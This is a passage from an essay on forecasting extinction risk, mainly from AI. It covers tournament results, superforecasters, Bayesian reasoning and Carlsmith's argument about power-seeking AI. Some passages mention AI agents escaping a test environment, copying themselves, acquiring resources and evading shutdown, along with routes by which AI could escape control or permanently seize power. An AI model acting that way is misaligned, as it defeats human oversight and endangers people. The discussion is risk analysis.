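The medians are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. The superforecasters' estimates for AI, nuclear war, engineered and natural diseases, and other natural causes add up to about 0.47 percent, less than half their estimate for extinction from any cause. Medians need not add up, and the list may omit some causes, but the gap is larger than their estimate for AI.

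How organisers ask the question can matter even more. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. Replying to a reader of the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a staff member wrote that the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, because many experts already had firm views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could move an estimate by a factor of ten.

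The experts were also an unusual group. About 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement consider AI a leading threat to humanity. A commenter pointed out that 51 percent of experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of superforecasters. The 3 percent figure therefore comes from AI experts willing to spend months on such a tournament, and other AI experts might well give a different number.

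Participants with high reciprocal scores, meaning those who best predicted other people's forecasts, gave lower estimates. The top fifth of domain experts put extinction from AI at 0.24 percent, and the top fifth of superforecasters put it at 0.088 percent. If people who are good at predicting forecasts are also good at predicting events, this is a reason to prefer the lower numbers. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters also scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting one another, and they were no better than experts at predicting what experts would say. They are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts for years, so they may already have known each other's opinions.

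### Why debate changed so few minds

Four months of discussion left the two groups almost as far apart as before, even though they could win money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no result will soon prove them wrong. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts would be.

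Bias is one possible explanation, but two people who start with very different priors will also stay far apart if the arguments they exchange are weak evidence, even if they weigh them fairly. Still, learning that careful, well-informed people disagree is also evidence, and one might have expected it to move participants further than it did.

Some participants blamed the format. They communicated through written comments, often waited more than a week for a reply, and had forgotten the details by the time it came. The institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023 by bringing together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree. Eleven were worried about AI and eleven, including nine superforecasters, were sceptical. Over eight weeks they read background material, held video calls and learned to summarise each other's arguments well. The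 median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025.

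The two groups started from different reference classes. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, as it usually has, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The worried participants started from the arrival of humans, after which many large mammals died out. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas sceptics wanted to see AI systems do dangerous things in practice. Both groups had an outside view, but weeks of good discussion did not help them agree on which one to use.

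The sceptics and the worried group agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 percent. They differed mainly on timing. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450.

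The institute also asked what evidence before 2030 would bring the groups' estimates closer together. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair of opponents. That figure averages over both possible answers, and the sceptics thought a positive finding very unlikely. They said such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 escaped their test environment, which is part of what the question describes, but copying themselves and evading shutdown would be a further step.

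### What happened to the near-term forecasts

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results. Four of the questions concerned the performance of AI systems on tests, and both groups had given each outcome less than an even chance:

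| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

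The last column is the likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' view. If the four results were independent, we could multiply these ratios to get about 65 to 1. But language models improved much faster than people expected, which raised all four scores, so the results are not independent. The combined evidence is therefore much weaker than 65 to 1, and perhaps only a little stronger than a single result.

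Experts did worse than superforecasters on green technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had expected 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. Experts had also expected faster change than superforecasters in AI, and there it made them more accurate. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

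Two simple rules also did well, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. This supports starting from the record when things move slowly or steadily. It doesn't help in judging extinction, because people can only check the no-change rule if extinction hasn't happened, so they will always find that it was right.

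### What this implies about extinction

The underestimates show that one of the sceptics' reference classes was out of date. Past predictions of advanced AI had mostly been too early, and some teams used this record to argue for slow progress. Like the rate at which mathematicians settled conjectures, this record came from a period when progress had different causes.

Anyone who gave extinction a low probability because they expected AI to develop slowly should therefore raise it, and the superforecasters' own answers suggest by how much. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who responded put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 percent, and at 1 percent if AGI arrived by 2070. Domain experts' estimate rose from 2 to 6 percent. Assuming early AGI raises the superforecasters' estimate more than fourfold, but the experts' estimate is still six times as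 high, compared with about nine times without that assumption. Most of the disagreement is about what would happen after AGI arrives, and test scores are not evidence about that.

A good record on near-term questions doesn't show who is better at judging extinction risk either. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero, so accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones. This weakens the argument that superforecasters must be right about extinction because they have been right about elections, but it doesn't favor the experts either.

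Waiting will not soon show which group's forecasts are better. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001 percent among superforecasters and 0.02 percent among experts, so both groups expect people to survive until then. Even survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters' 0.38 percent over the experts' 3 percent by a factor of only 1.03. About 100 independent risks of this size would have to pass without disaster before we could say with some confidence which forecasts were better.

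### Newer panels

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a large panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from April and May 2026, which repeated a question from the previous summer. Panelists placed AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale whose levels are comparisons with the past. Level 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, level 9 is the technology of a millennium, such as farming, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

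Experts gave 35 percent to level 8, 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10, and superforecasters gave nearly the same answers. Among people who took both surveys, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points and the experts' by 0.20. The superforecasters had been more cautious in 2022, but they now expected some milestones slightly earlier than the experts did, including AGI in 2047 rather than 2050.

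Both groups were still cautious. They forecast the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take a human expert, that AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026. Both groups' medians were about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, and with more than seven months of the year left, METR reported a model that could handle tasks of just over three hours.

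People can expect AI to have a very large impact without expecting a disaster. In the same survey, 58 percent of experts and 70 percent of superforecasters thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive. Rising estimates of AI's importance therefore don't show that the panel now agrees with people who fear extinction.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI forecasting systems provide another test of base rates, because they can look up far more past cases than a person can. The institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, takes some questions from regularly updated data, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict, where a forecaster can calculate a base rate. The rest come from prediction platforms and often concern events with no close precedent.

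The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems matched superforecasters on the data questions in May 2026. By July, a system from Cassi AI also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions. This order fits the idea that finding and applying base rates is the easier part of forecasting to automate. The comparison is uncertain, however, because superforecasters last answered questions for the benchmark in 2024, and the institute has to extrapolate from those results.

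*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a separate contest that compares bots with people on current questions. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

AI progress is a notable exception to this success. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by the end of the year, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November. Some experts deny that there is anything to explain, since a few surprises in one fast-moving field may be a single error that shows up in many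 questions, as in the 2022 tournament. But an error that recurs in the same direction for several years is also a track record, and a forecaster who took the outside view of AI forecasts would now adjust them toward faster progress.

AI forecasters also have trouble with conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The institute found about a year ago that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Policy depends on such questions, such as whether a limit on AI development would make a catastrophe less likely, but few historical cases differ only in the policy. The institute's researchers are therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations. The researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and replay the game repeatedly to get a base rate for each choice.

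## How to combine a base rate with an argument about causes

A forecaster who has both a base rate for an event and an argument about how it would happen can combine them with Bayes' rule. The base rate gives the prior odds, which the forecaster multiplies by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how much more likely such a good argument would be to turn up if the event were coming than if it weren't. Much of the dispute about method is over this ratio. Some forecasters give arguments about causes moderate weight, while others treat the ratio as close to 1, so the argument barely changes the odds. A third group thinks the base rate is hardly worth starting from when nothing like the event has happened before.

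### Starting from the base rate and adjusting

*Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) advises forecasters to balance the outside view against the inside view. Its example is Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, who distrusted his research assistants' estimates of how long a task would take. He doubled each estimate and moved to the next larger unit of time, so that an hour became two days. If an assistant delivered on time, Summers would reduce the correction for that person.

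AI Impacts' review of the tournament research describes a fuller routine. The forecaster divides the question into parts, finds a base rate for each, adjusts it cautiously for the details of the case, and then looks for other people's views. Under Bayes' rule, the order in which one considers the base rate and the details makes no difference. But people tend to adjust too little from the first number they consider, as the prediction market company Kalshi explains in a newsletter, so that number should be meaningful. For the same reason, a forecaster who starts from a bad reference class will stay too close to its base rate.

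The advice doesn't settle how far to adjust. Tetlock and Gardner say that the best forecasters usually change their estimates in small steps, such as from 40 to 35 percent, but make large changes when the evidence is strong. One reader complained that most of their commandments recommend a balance between two extremes without giving enough context to find it. Kahneman and Tversky's formula for predicting book sales gives the size of the adjustment, but it requires the correlation between past predictions and outcomes, which nobody has for predictions of human extinction.

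Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting* describes the commandments as "experimentally demonstrated" to improve accuracy. The evidence for using comparison classes is good. According to AI Impacts, forecasts whose authors reported using them had an average Brier score of 0.17, against 0.26 for the next best technique in the training. But the advice to start with a comparison class and then adjust comes from Tetlock's wider research and his interviews with superforecasters, and the AI Impacts review mentions no experiment that tested that order against another.

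### Stopping at the base rate

A stricter rule is to use only the base rate, because details often make forecasts worse. Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* describes an experiment on Christmas shopping. People who planned where, when and how they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while those who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so planning made the forecasts less accurate.

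Ignoring the details of a case can be sensible when their likelihood ratio is close to 1. Suppose that 98 percent of projects that finish on time begin with a convincing plan, and so do 95 percent of those that finish late. A convincing plan then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.03, so a forecaster who ignores it loses almost no information and avoids giving it too much weight.

Hanson took a similar attitude to his forecast of the next jump in economic growth. He expected people to offer excuses for treating the jump as an exception, and advised keeping "a wary open mind". taw, by contrast, thought the failure of past beliefs in a new world was reason enough to dismiss the singularity.

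### Whether the outside view should end the discussion

Yudkowsky objected that people were using "outside view" as a signal to stop gathering arguments. He accepted that stopping is sometimes right, for instance when repeated experiments have settled a question or when someone offers no positive evidence for an improbable claim. Stopping is also right in cases like the student's assignments.

Yudkowsky argued that the case for stopping at the base rate does not carry over to AI. Students predict better when they ignore their plans, but the experiments that found this don't show that people predict a new technology better by looking at the growth rates of farming and industry and ignoring how the technology works. For AI, he preferred to reason about causes and to make only weak, qualitative predictions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself without the rest of the economy keeping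 pace. Such a prediction doesn't depend on a detailed plan, so the shopping experiment is little evidence against it. However, vague predictions are harder to score, and the people who make them learn less from their mistakes.

Hanson denied that he had tried to end the discussion. He had spent more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than most people had, and his own case rested on more than one extrapolation. He saw the inside and outside views as a continuum, with longer chains of inference toward the inside end, so the issue for him was how well grounded Yudkowsky's concepts were. He asked what the concept of "intelligence" leaves out and why leaving it out is reasonable.

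Yudkowsky did not think an argument automatically won because its concepts were closer to the surface. He also complained that letting people explore an argument, while treating anyone who relies on it as vain, is not much better than forbidding it. Another commenter defended Hanson by distinguishing between predicting that a certain kind of argument will be weak and refusing to hear it, which Yudkowsky had conflated. This distinction seems right, because a forecaster can expect the next argument to have a likelihood ratio near 1 and still change that judgement after reading it.

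The same thread shows how asking for the ratio can help. Hanson said that the lack of any "eaten" stars was weak evidence that aliens do not consume stars. One participant asked for his likelihood ratio, assuming there are aliens within radio range. Another suggested that intact stars would then be about 99 percent likely if the aliens left stars alone and 1 percent likely if they ate them. That is a ratio of 99, which is strong evidence, and the participants could estimate it without deciding whether it belonged to the inside or the outside view.

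### Why Kokotajlo wanted to drop the phrase

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the AI Impacts review, at first wanted people to use the outside view far more. Two years later, in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he recommended that they permanently stop using the term. He had heard someone say that because nobody has seen AGI take off, any attempt to understand it must rely on the outside view. He thought this was backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there had been many earlier cases.

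The phrase originally meant reference class forecasting. From memories of hundreds of conversations, Kokotajlo listed other things that people now called by the same name, and their experimental support varies greatly:

| Method called the "outside view" | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | Good, from project data and forecasting tournaments |
| Deferring to a crowd, a market or a survey of experts | Good for short-range questions, where pooled forecasts usually beat a typical individual |
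| Extending a trend | Some; individuals failed to beat a simple trend rule on the resolved questions of the 2022 tournament |
| Averaging the results of several methods, with weights chosen by intuition | Indirect; the tournament results mostly concern averaging the forecasts of several people |
| Moving an estimate by a guessed amount to correct for a bias | None from the tournaments |
| Doubting a claim because it sounds weird | None from the tournaments |
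| Relying on a prior that comes from intuition | None from the tournaments |

His list for "inside view" was just as mixed, including detailed models of causes, expert knowledge, vivid imagination and deference to a few trusted people. A forecast of AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra appeared on both lists.

Kokotajlo thought each method had its uses, but he objected that calling them all "the outside view" gave the less tested ones the credibility of reference class forecasting. Someone who says that a catastrophe is unlikely "on the outside view" may be relying on a set of past cases or only on a feeling that the claim sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo suggested naming the method instead, and using "analogy" when the cases are few or only loosely similar. By that standard, the comparison between AI and the invention of farming is an analogy.

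A later reviewer on the same site found the advice too absolute. The reviewer argued that people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy", but the concepts are still worth having. People should avoid a word for a while only to recover what they meant by it, in the reviewer's view, and the reviewer remembered the slogan "taboo the outside view" harming conversations more than it helped them. The reviewer preferred that speakers consider a more specific term and that listeners ask what they mean. Kokotajlo called this version very sensible but stood by his own. Another commenter still found the two lists useful as rough categories, because one contains methods for finding patterns and the other contains methods for finding mechanisms.

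The moderate advice keeps most of the benefit, because once a speaker has named the past cases they have in mind, or admitted there are none, it matters little whether they also use the phrase.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

An argument about causes may end with a very precise probability and still contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for taking this into account. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument about it is sound. Then:

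P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The argument gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose a safety report puts this at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 1 in a million to the overall probability of catastrophe, and the possibility that the report is sound contributes about 1 in a billion. The total is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

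Ord and colleagues estimate P(not A) by taking an outside view of arguments. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though lives depend on the sums. An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations:

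- Lord Kelvin's theory made the Earth 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew about the heat from radioactive decay.
- The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.
- NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

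Their main case is the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes particles together at very high energy. Some people feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Some had also feared that an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York, might turn the planet into an exotic substance called strange matter. Physicists put the Brookhaven risk below 2 in a billion a year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing an error.

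The safety case for the Brookhaven collider did contain a mistake. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and Moon had survived natural collisions of the same kind for billions of years. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this reasoning ignored the observation selection effect. They corrected for it and calculated that the risk was at most 1 in a trillion a year, an even lower limit than before. The mistake had not hidden any danger, but the experts did not know that when they relied on the argument.

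Ord and colleagues calculate how small the risk from a flawed safety argument would have to be for the Large Hadron Collider to be acceptable. If society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 of the 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability that the argument is flawed, P(not A), times the probability of disaster if it is, P(X | not A), must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 of this quality is seriously flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent. They thought it would be overly bold to assume it was that low without further argument, and they called for more analysis before the collider ran. It has since run for years without destroying the Earth, though the same selection effect limits how much that tells us about the risk.

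The least certain number in this calculation is P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. A mistake in a safety report doesn't cause a collider to produce black holes. If the risk given a flaw is also 1 in a billion, correcting for possible flaws doesn't change the estimate. Ord and colleagues answer a related objection, that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil, by noting that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. A collider differs from a pencil because physicists had described ways in which it might do harm. That is a reason to assign a higher probability to the collider, but it doesn't establish how much higher.

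Independent arguments help more than extra precision in a single one. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that the new collider was safe. First, several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they did not evaporate, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge. They would have to shed it quickly for the collider's black holes to pose a danger that those made by cosmic rays do not. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the second is flawed in a tenth of the cases where the first is, that chance rises to 1 in 10,000.

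The formula also lowers very high risk estimates when the argument behind them might be flawed. Suppose an argument concludes that superhuman AI has a 99 percent chance of killing everyone. A reader thinks the argument has a one in five chance of being flawed, and puts the risk at 5 percent if it is. The overall probability is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 80 percent. With an even chance of a flaw, it is 52 percent. To reach 99 percent overall, the reader would have to be almost certain that the argument is sound or believe the risk is extremely high even without it.

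Even a critic who gives that argument only a 5 percent chance of being sound cannot consistently put the risk much below 5 percent. Doubt about the argument moves the estimate toward what the critic would believe without it, but the estimate can be close to zero only if the critic is nearly certain that the argument fails.

### From a base rate to a posterior for AI

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives an inside view that readers can examine step by step. The argument is that AI systems with badly chosen goals would have reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, and that people might lose control of them for good. It has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. In 2023 a group of superforecasters estimated the same probabilities, which Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting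 the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
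| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith had found that low and high guesses for each premise gave totals from about 1 to 40 percent, and in 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that thinks advanced AI would probably kill everyone, used a three-step version of the argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He gave the steps probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. Carlsmith's probabilities for the same steps had given about 5 percent. Breaking the question into steps shows where people disagree, but it doesn't make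 their estimates converge.

Suppose a reader starts with a 1 percent chance of such a catastrophe. This is an assumption, though it falls within the wide range that reference classes gave for extinction by 2070. The prior odds are 1 to 99. The reader then studies Carlsmith's argument and can't find a serious error in it. If an argument would hold up this well 90 percent of the time when a catastrophe was coming and 30 percent of the time when none was, the likelihood ratio is 3:

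posterior odds = (1/99) × 3 = 3/99

The argument raises the probability from 1 percent to about 3 percent. The 30 percent is an estimate of how often clever people can make a good case for something that never happens. If they could do this only 9 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 10 and the probability would rise to about 9 percent. Nobody has counted how often false warnings come with arguments this good, so the reader has to guess that rate as well as the base rate for catastrophes.

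The reader could instead use the flawed-argument formula, treating Carlsmith's 5 percent as the risk if his analysis is about right and the 1 percent base rate as the risk if it isn't. If the analysis has a 60 percent chance of being about right, the result is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4 percent. This formula suits an argument whose author has already weighed everything and arrived at a probability, while the likelihood ratio suits an argument that the reader treats as new evidence. The two methods give similar results here only because of the numbers chosen. Applying one after the other would count the argument twice.

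### Counting the same evidence twice

Carlsmith's 5 percent already includes some of the outside view. He writes that his scenario feels like one very specific way for things to go, and that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He also notes that the people he discusses AI with most are heavily selected for being worried about it. He tried, "hazily", to allow for both doubts in his probabilities.

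Carlsmith's 5 percent already allows for the failure of past visions of the future, so a critic who lowers it for that reason counts the same doubt twice. Suppose Carlsmith would have said 10 percent without this doubt, or odds of 1 to 9, and halved those odds to 1 to 18, or about 5 percent, to account for it. Halving them again gives 1 to 36, or 2.7 percent. Carlsmith doesn't say how large his allowance was, so readers can't simply remove it and substitute their own.

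Double counting can also make a risk look too high. A reader might take a base rate of 6 percent from what humans did to other species and multiply the odds by 3 because of an argument that intelligence gives one species power over others. The result is a probability of 16 percent. But if the argument rests mainly on what humans did to other species, the base rate already includes that evidence. Only the parts of the argument that rest on something else, such as experiments on how AI systems acquire goals, should change the odds further.

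Other people's forecasts raise the same problem. The superforecasters' direct estimate for Carlsmith's scenario was 1 percent, and he lowered his own only somewhat, partly because he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would consider the risk lower than he did. He accepted that their low number had to reduce his estimate at least a little if a high one would have raised it. How far he should lower it depends on how surprising the result was, and he thinks he would have expected it.

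### Multiplying steps that depend on one another

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each stage, for a combined chance of just under 2 percent. By the time Yudkowsky discussed the forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Trump had passed four of the stages. By Silver's estimates, Trump had a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74 percent, and he went on to win the nomination.

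Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes people make when they estimate an event's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. They don't fully assume, when estimating each stage, that the earlier ones have succeeded. For example, a candidate who has won four times is probably stronger than anyone thought. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also tend to give each stage a moderate probability, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into more stages.

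The first mistake can be large, as an example with invented numbers for the AI argument shows. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that advanced AI is hard to control. If it is, Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises each have a 90 percent chance of being true. If it is easy to control, each has a 10 percent chance. Each premise then has a 42 percent chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 7 percent. But the premises tend to be true together because they share a cause. The correct figure is 0.4 × 0.9³ + 0.6 × 0.1³, or 29 percent, about four times as high.

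Carlsmith avoided the formal error by making each probability conditional on the earlier premises. He acknowledged that it is still hard to fully imagine what one would believe if those premises had all come true. He also treated his total as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false, and would have added a percentage point or two for this.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages is still valid when each one is conditional on the earlier stages. Several commenters disliked the word "fallacy" because it lets people dismiss a calculation without finding a mistake in it. One who had taken part in the forecasting tournament recalled that the best forecasters multiplied the probabilities of stages all the time.

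A dispute from 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether someone has properly conditioned each step of an argument on the steps before it. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the chance that misaligned AI would kill or disempower everyone at 2.6 percent. He multiplied a 90 percent chance that someone builds superhuman AI by the chances that four successive safeguards fail, which he put at 30, 30, 40 and 80 percent. He knew of Yudkowsky's warning and said that he had conditioned each step on the earlier ones. Harms (2026) replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that he had not imagined those conditions fully enough, and objected to his taking "the outside view on each step". Using a moderate default number for each step can produce almost any total. For example, someone who gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving AI in each of the next hundred years, because 99 percent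 sounds reasonable, ends up with a 63 percent chance of extinction.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes a similar mistake, in which people can inflate a risk by listing many routes to it. Suppose there are ten ways for an AI to escape control, each with a 10 percent chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent. If all ten depend on the same weakness in security, the chance may be little more than 10 percent.

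One way to check for these errors is to estimate the total probability directly and compare it with the product of the steps. The superforecasters' direct estimate of 1 percent was about five times the product of their median answers. Group medians need not multiply exactly, but a gap that large suggests that some forecasters did not fully imagine the earlier premises coming true when estimating the later ones, or that their direct estimates included other routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith's three-step and six-step estimates agreed, but he had deliberately made his numbers consistent, so the agreement is less reassuring.

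## How past warnings of catastrophe turned out

To weigh an argument for a coming catastrophe, a forecaster needs to know roughly how often people give good arguments for catastrophes that never come. Several critics of the warnings about AI think we can already answer this from history. People have predicted the end of civilisation for at least a century, often with reasons that impressed their contemporaries, and it has not ended.

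### The argument from failed warnings

Most of the predictions Mueller collects are about war. Besides the British prime minister and Morgenthau, he quotes the ambassador Joseph Grew, who thought a war with the Soviet Union was as certain as anything in the world, and the historian Arnold Toynbee, who expected a war worse than the Second World War. A 1982 bestseller, *The Fate of the Earth*, told readers they would soon have to choose between abolishing nuclear weapons and dying. Instead, the Cold War ended with hardly a shot fired. Mueller says the alarmists then moved on to Japan, China and terrorism, and are now left with AI.

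Others made the same case that autumn. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, attributes AI alarmism to a mixture of religious hysteria and hostility to machines, and The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) calls the end of the world one of humanity's oldest slogans. CSIS cites writers in the early 1970s who thought the planet could not sustain four billion people, half the number it has now.

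Past false alarms are a serious argument against a present warning if they seemed equally well founded at the time. *On AI Doom*, a 2026 essay that takes the danger from AI seriously, accepts that if every generation had expected its own destruction for good reasons, it would be rational to disregard most of the current generation's fears, however reasonable they sounded.

Palladium strengthens the argument by describing how people kept their fears after the original reasons had failed. When it became clear that nuclear explosions alone would not end civilisation, people feared lasting radiation, and later a nuclear winter caused by smoke. Fear of pollution gave way to fear of global warming. If people expect disaster whatever the evidence, they will find an argument for it whether or not the danger is real. A new argument then has a likelihood ratio close to 1, even if nobody can refute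 it.

In *The Doom Franchise*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) similarly argues that the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book about the future of the world economy, made older fears of overpopulation look scientific. He thinks charts of rapidly improving AI do the same for older fears about machines. But he says that scenarios such as "AI 2027" describe what companies with trillions of dollars are trying to build. This weakens the comparison, because nobody was investing trillions of dollars to cause the famines that people feared.

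Mueller's list also contains less evidence than its length suggests. Grew, Toynbee, Morgenthau and *The Fate of the Earth* all warned of another great war, so the single fact that no such war has come counts against all four. Several of the predictions were stated as near certainties. Mueller notes that people who warn about AI are more cautious than Morgenthau, who believed that nothing could prevent a nuclear war. The failure of many near-certain predictions is a good reason to distrust claims of near certainty, but it is weaker evidence against a 10 percent risk.

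### What picked examples can show

Scott Alexander has complained that people often answer warnings about AI with a single example of a fear that proved unfounded, such as global cooling or, in one case, coffee. He replies that people have also feared things that did happen, and asks why AI should resemble the unfounded fears more than the ones that came true.

He objects to how people choose their examples. Suppose people have issued 1,000 serious warnings. A critic who wants ten false ones can easily find them whether 900 of the warnings were false or only 100, so the ten examples are very weak evidence of how often warnings are false. Ten warnings drawn at random would be much stronger evidence.

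Alexander thinks anyone who appeals to past panics must first show that people panic over nothing more often than they ignore real dangers. He doubts anyone has done this and suspects it may be impossible. He admits that requiring this would eliminate more than 90 percent of public discussion, so he does not apply the rule strictly.

Alexander found the same weakness in an argument from his own side. The AI researcher Stuart Russell often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had enjoyed this story as a warning against being too sure that superintelligent AI is impossible, but he later saw that it had the same form as the argument about coffee. It shows that one confident denial was wrong, which refutes only the few people who claim complete certainty.

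Kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that people did use them to organise revolutions in England and France, so even the coffee example may not have been a false warning. Counting false warnings requires first deciding what each warning claimed and whether it came true.

### Green and Armstrong's count

Two research teams have tried to do better than picking examples. In *Forecasting global climate change*, Green and Armstrong (2014) used past alarms to forecast how the warning about global warming would turn out. Their method, structured analogies, had improved experts' forecasts of conflicts.

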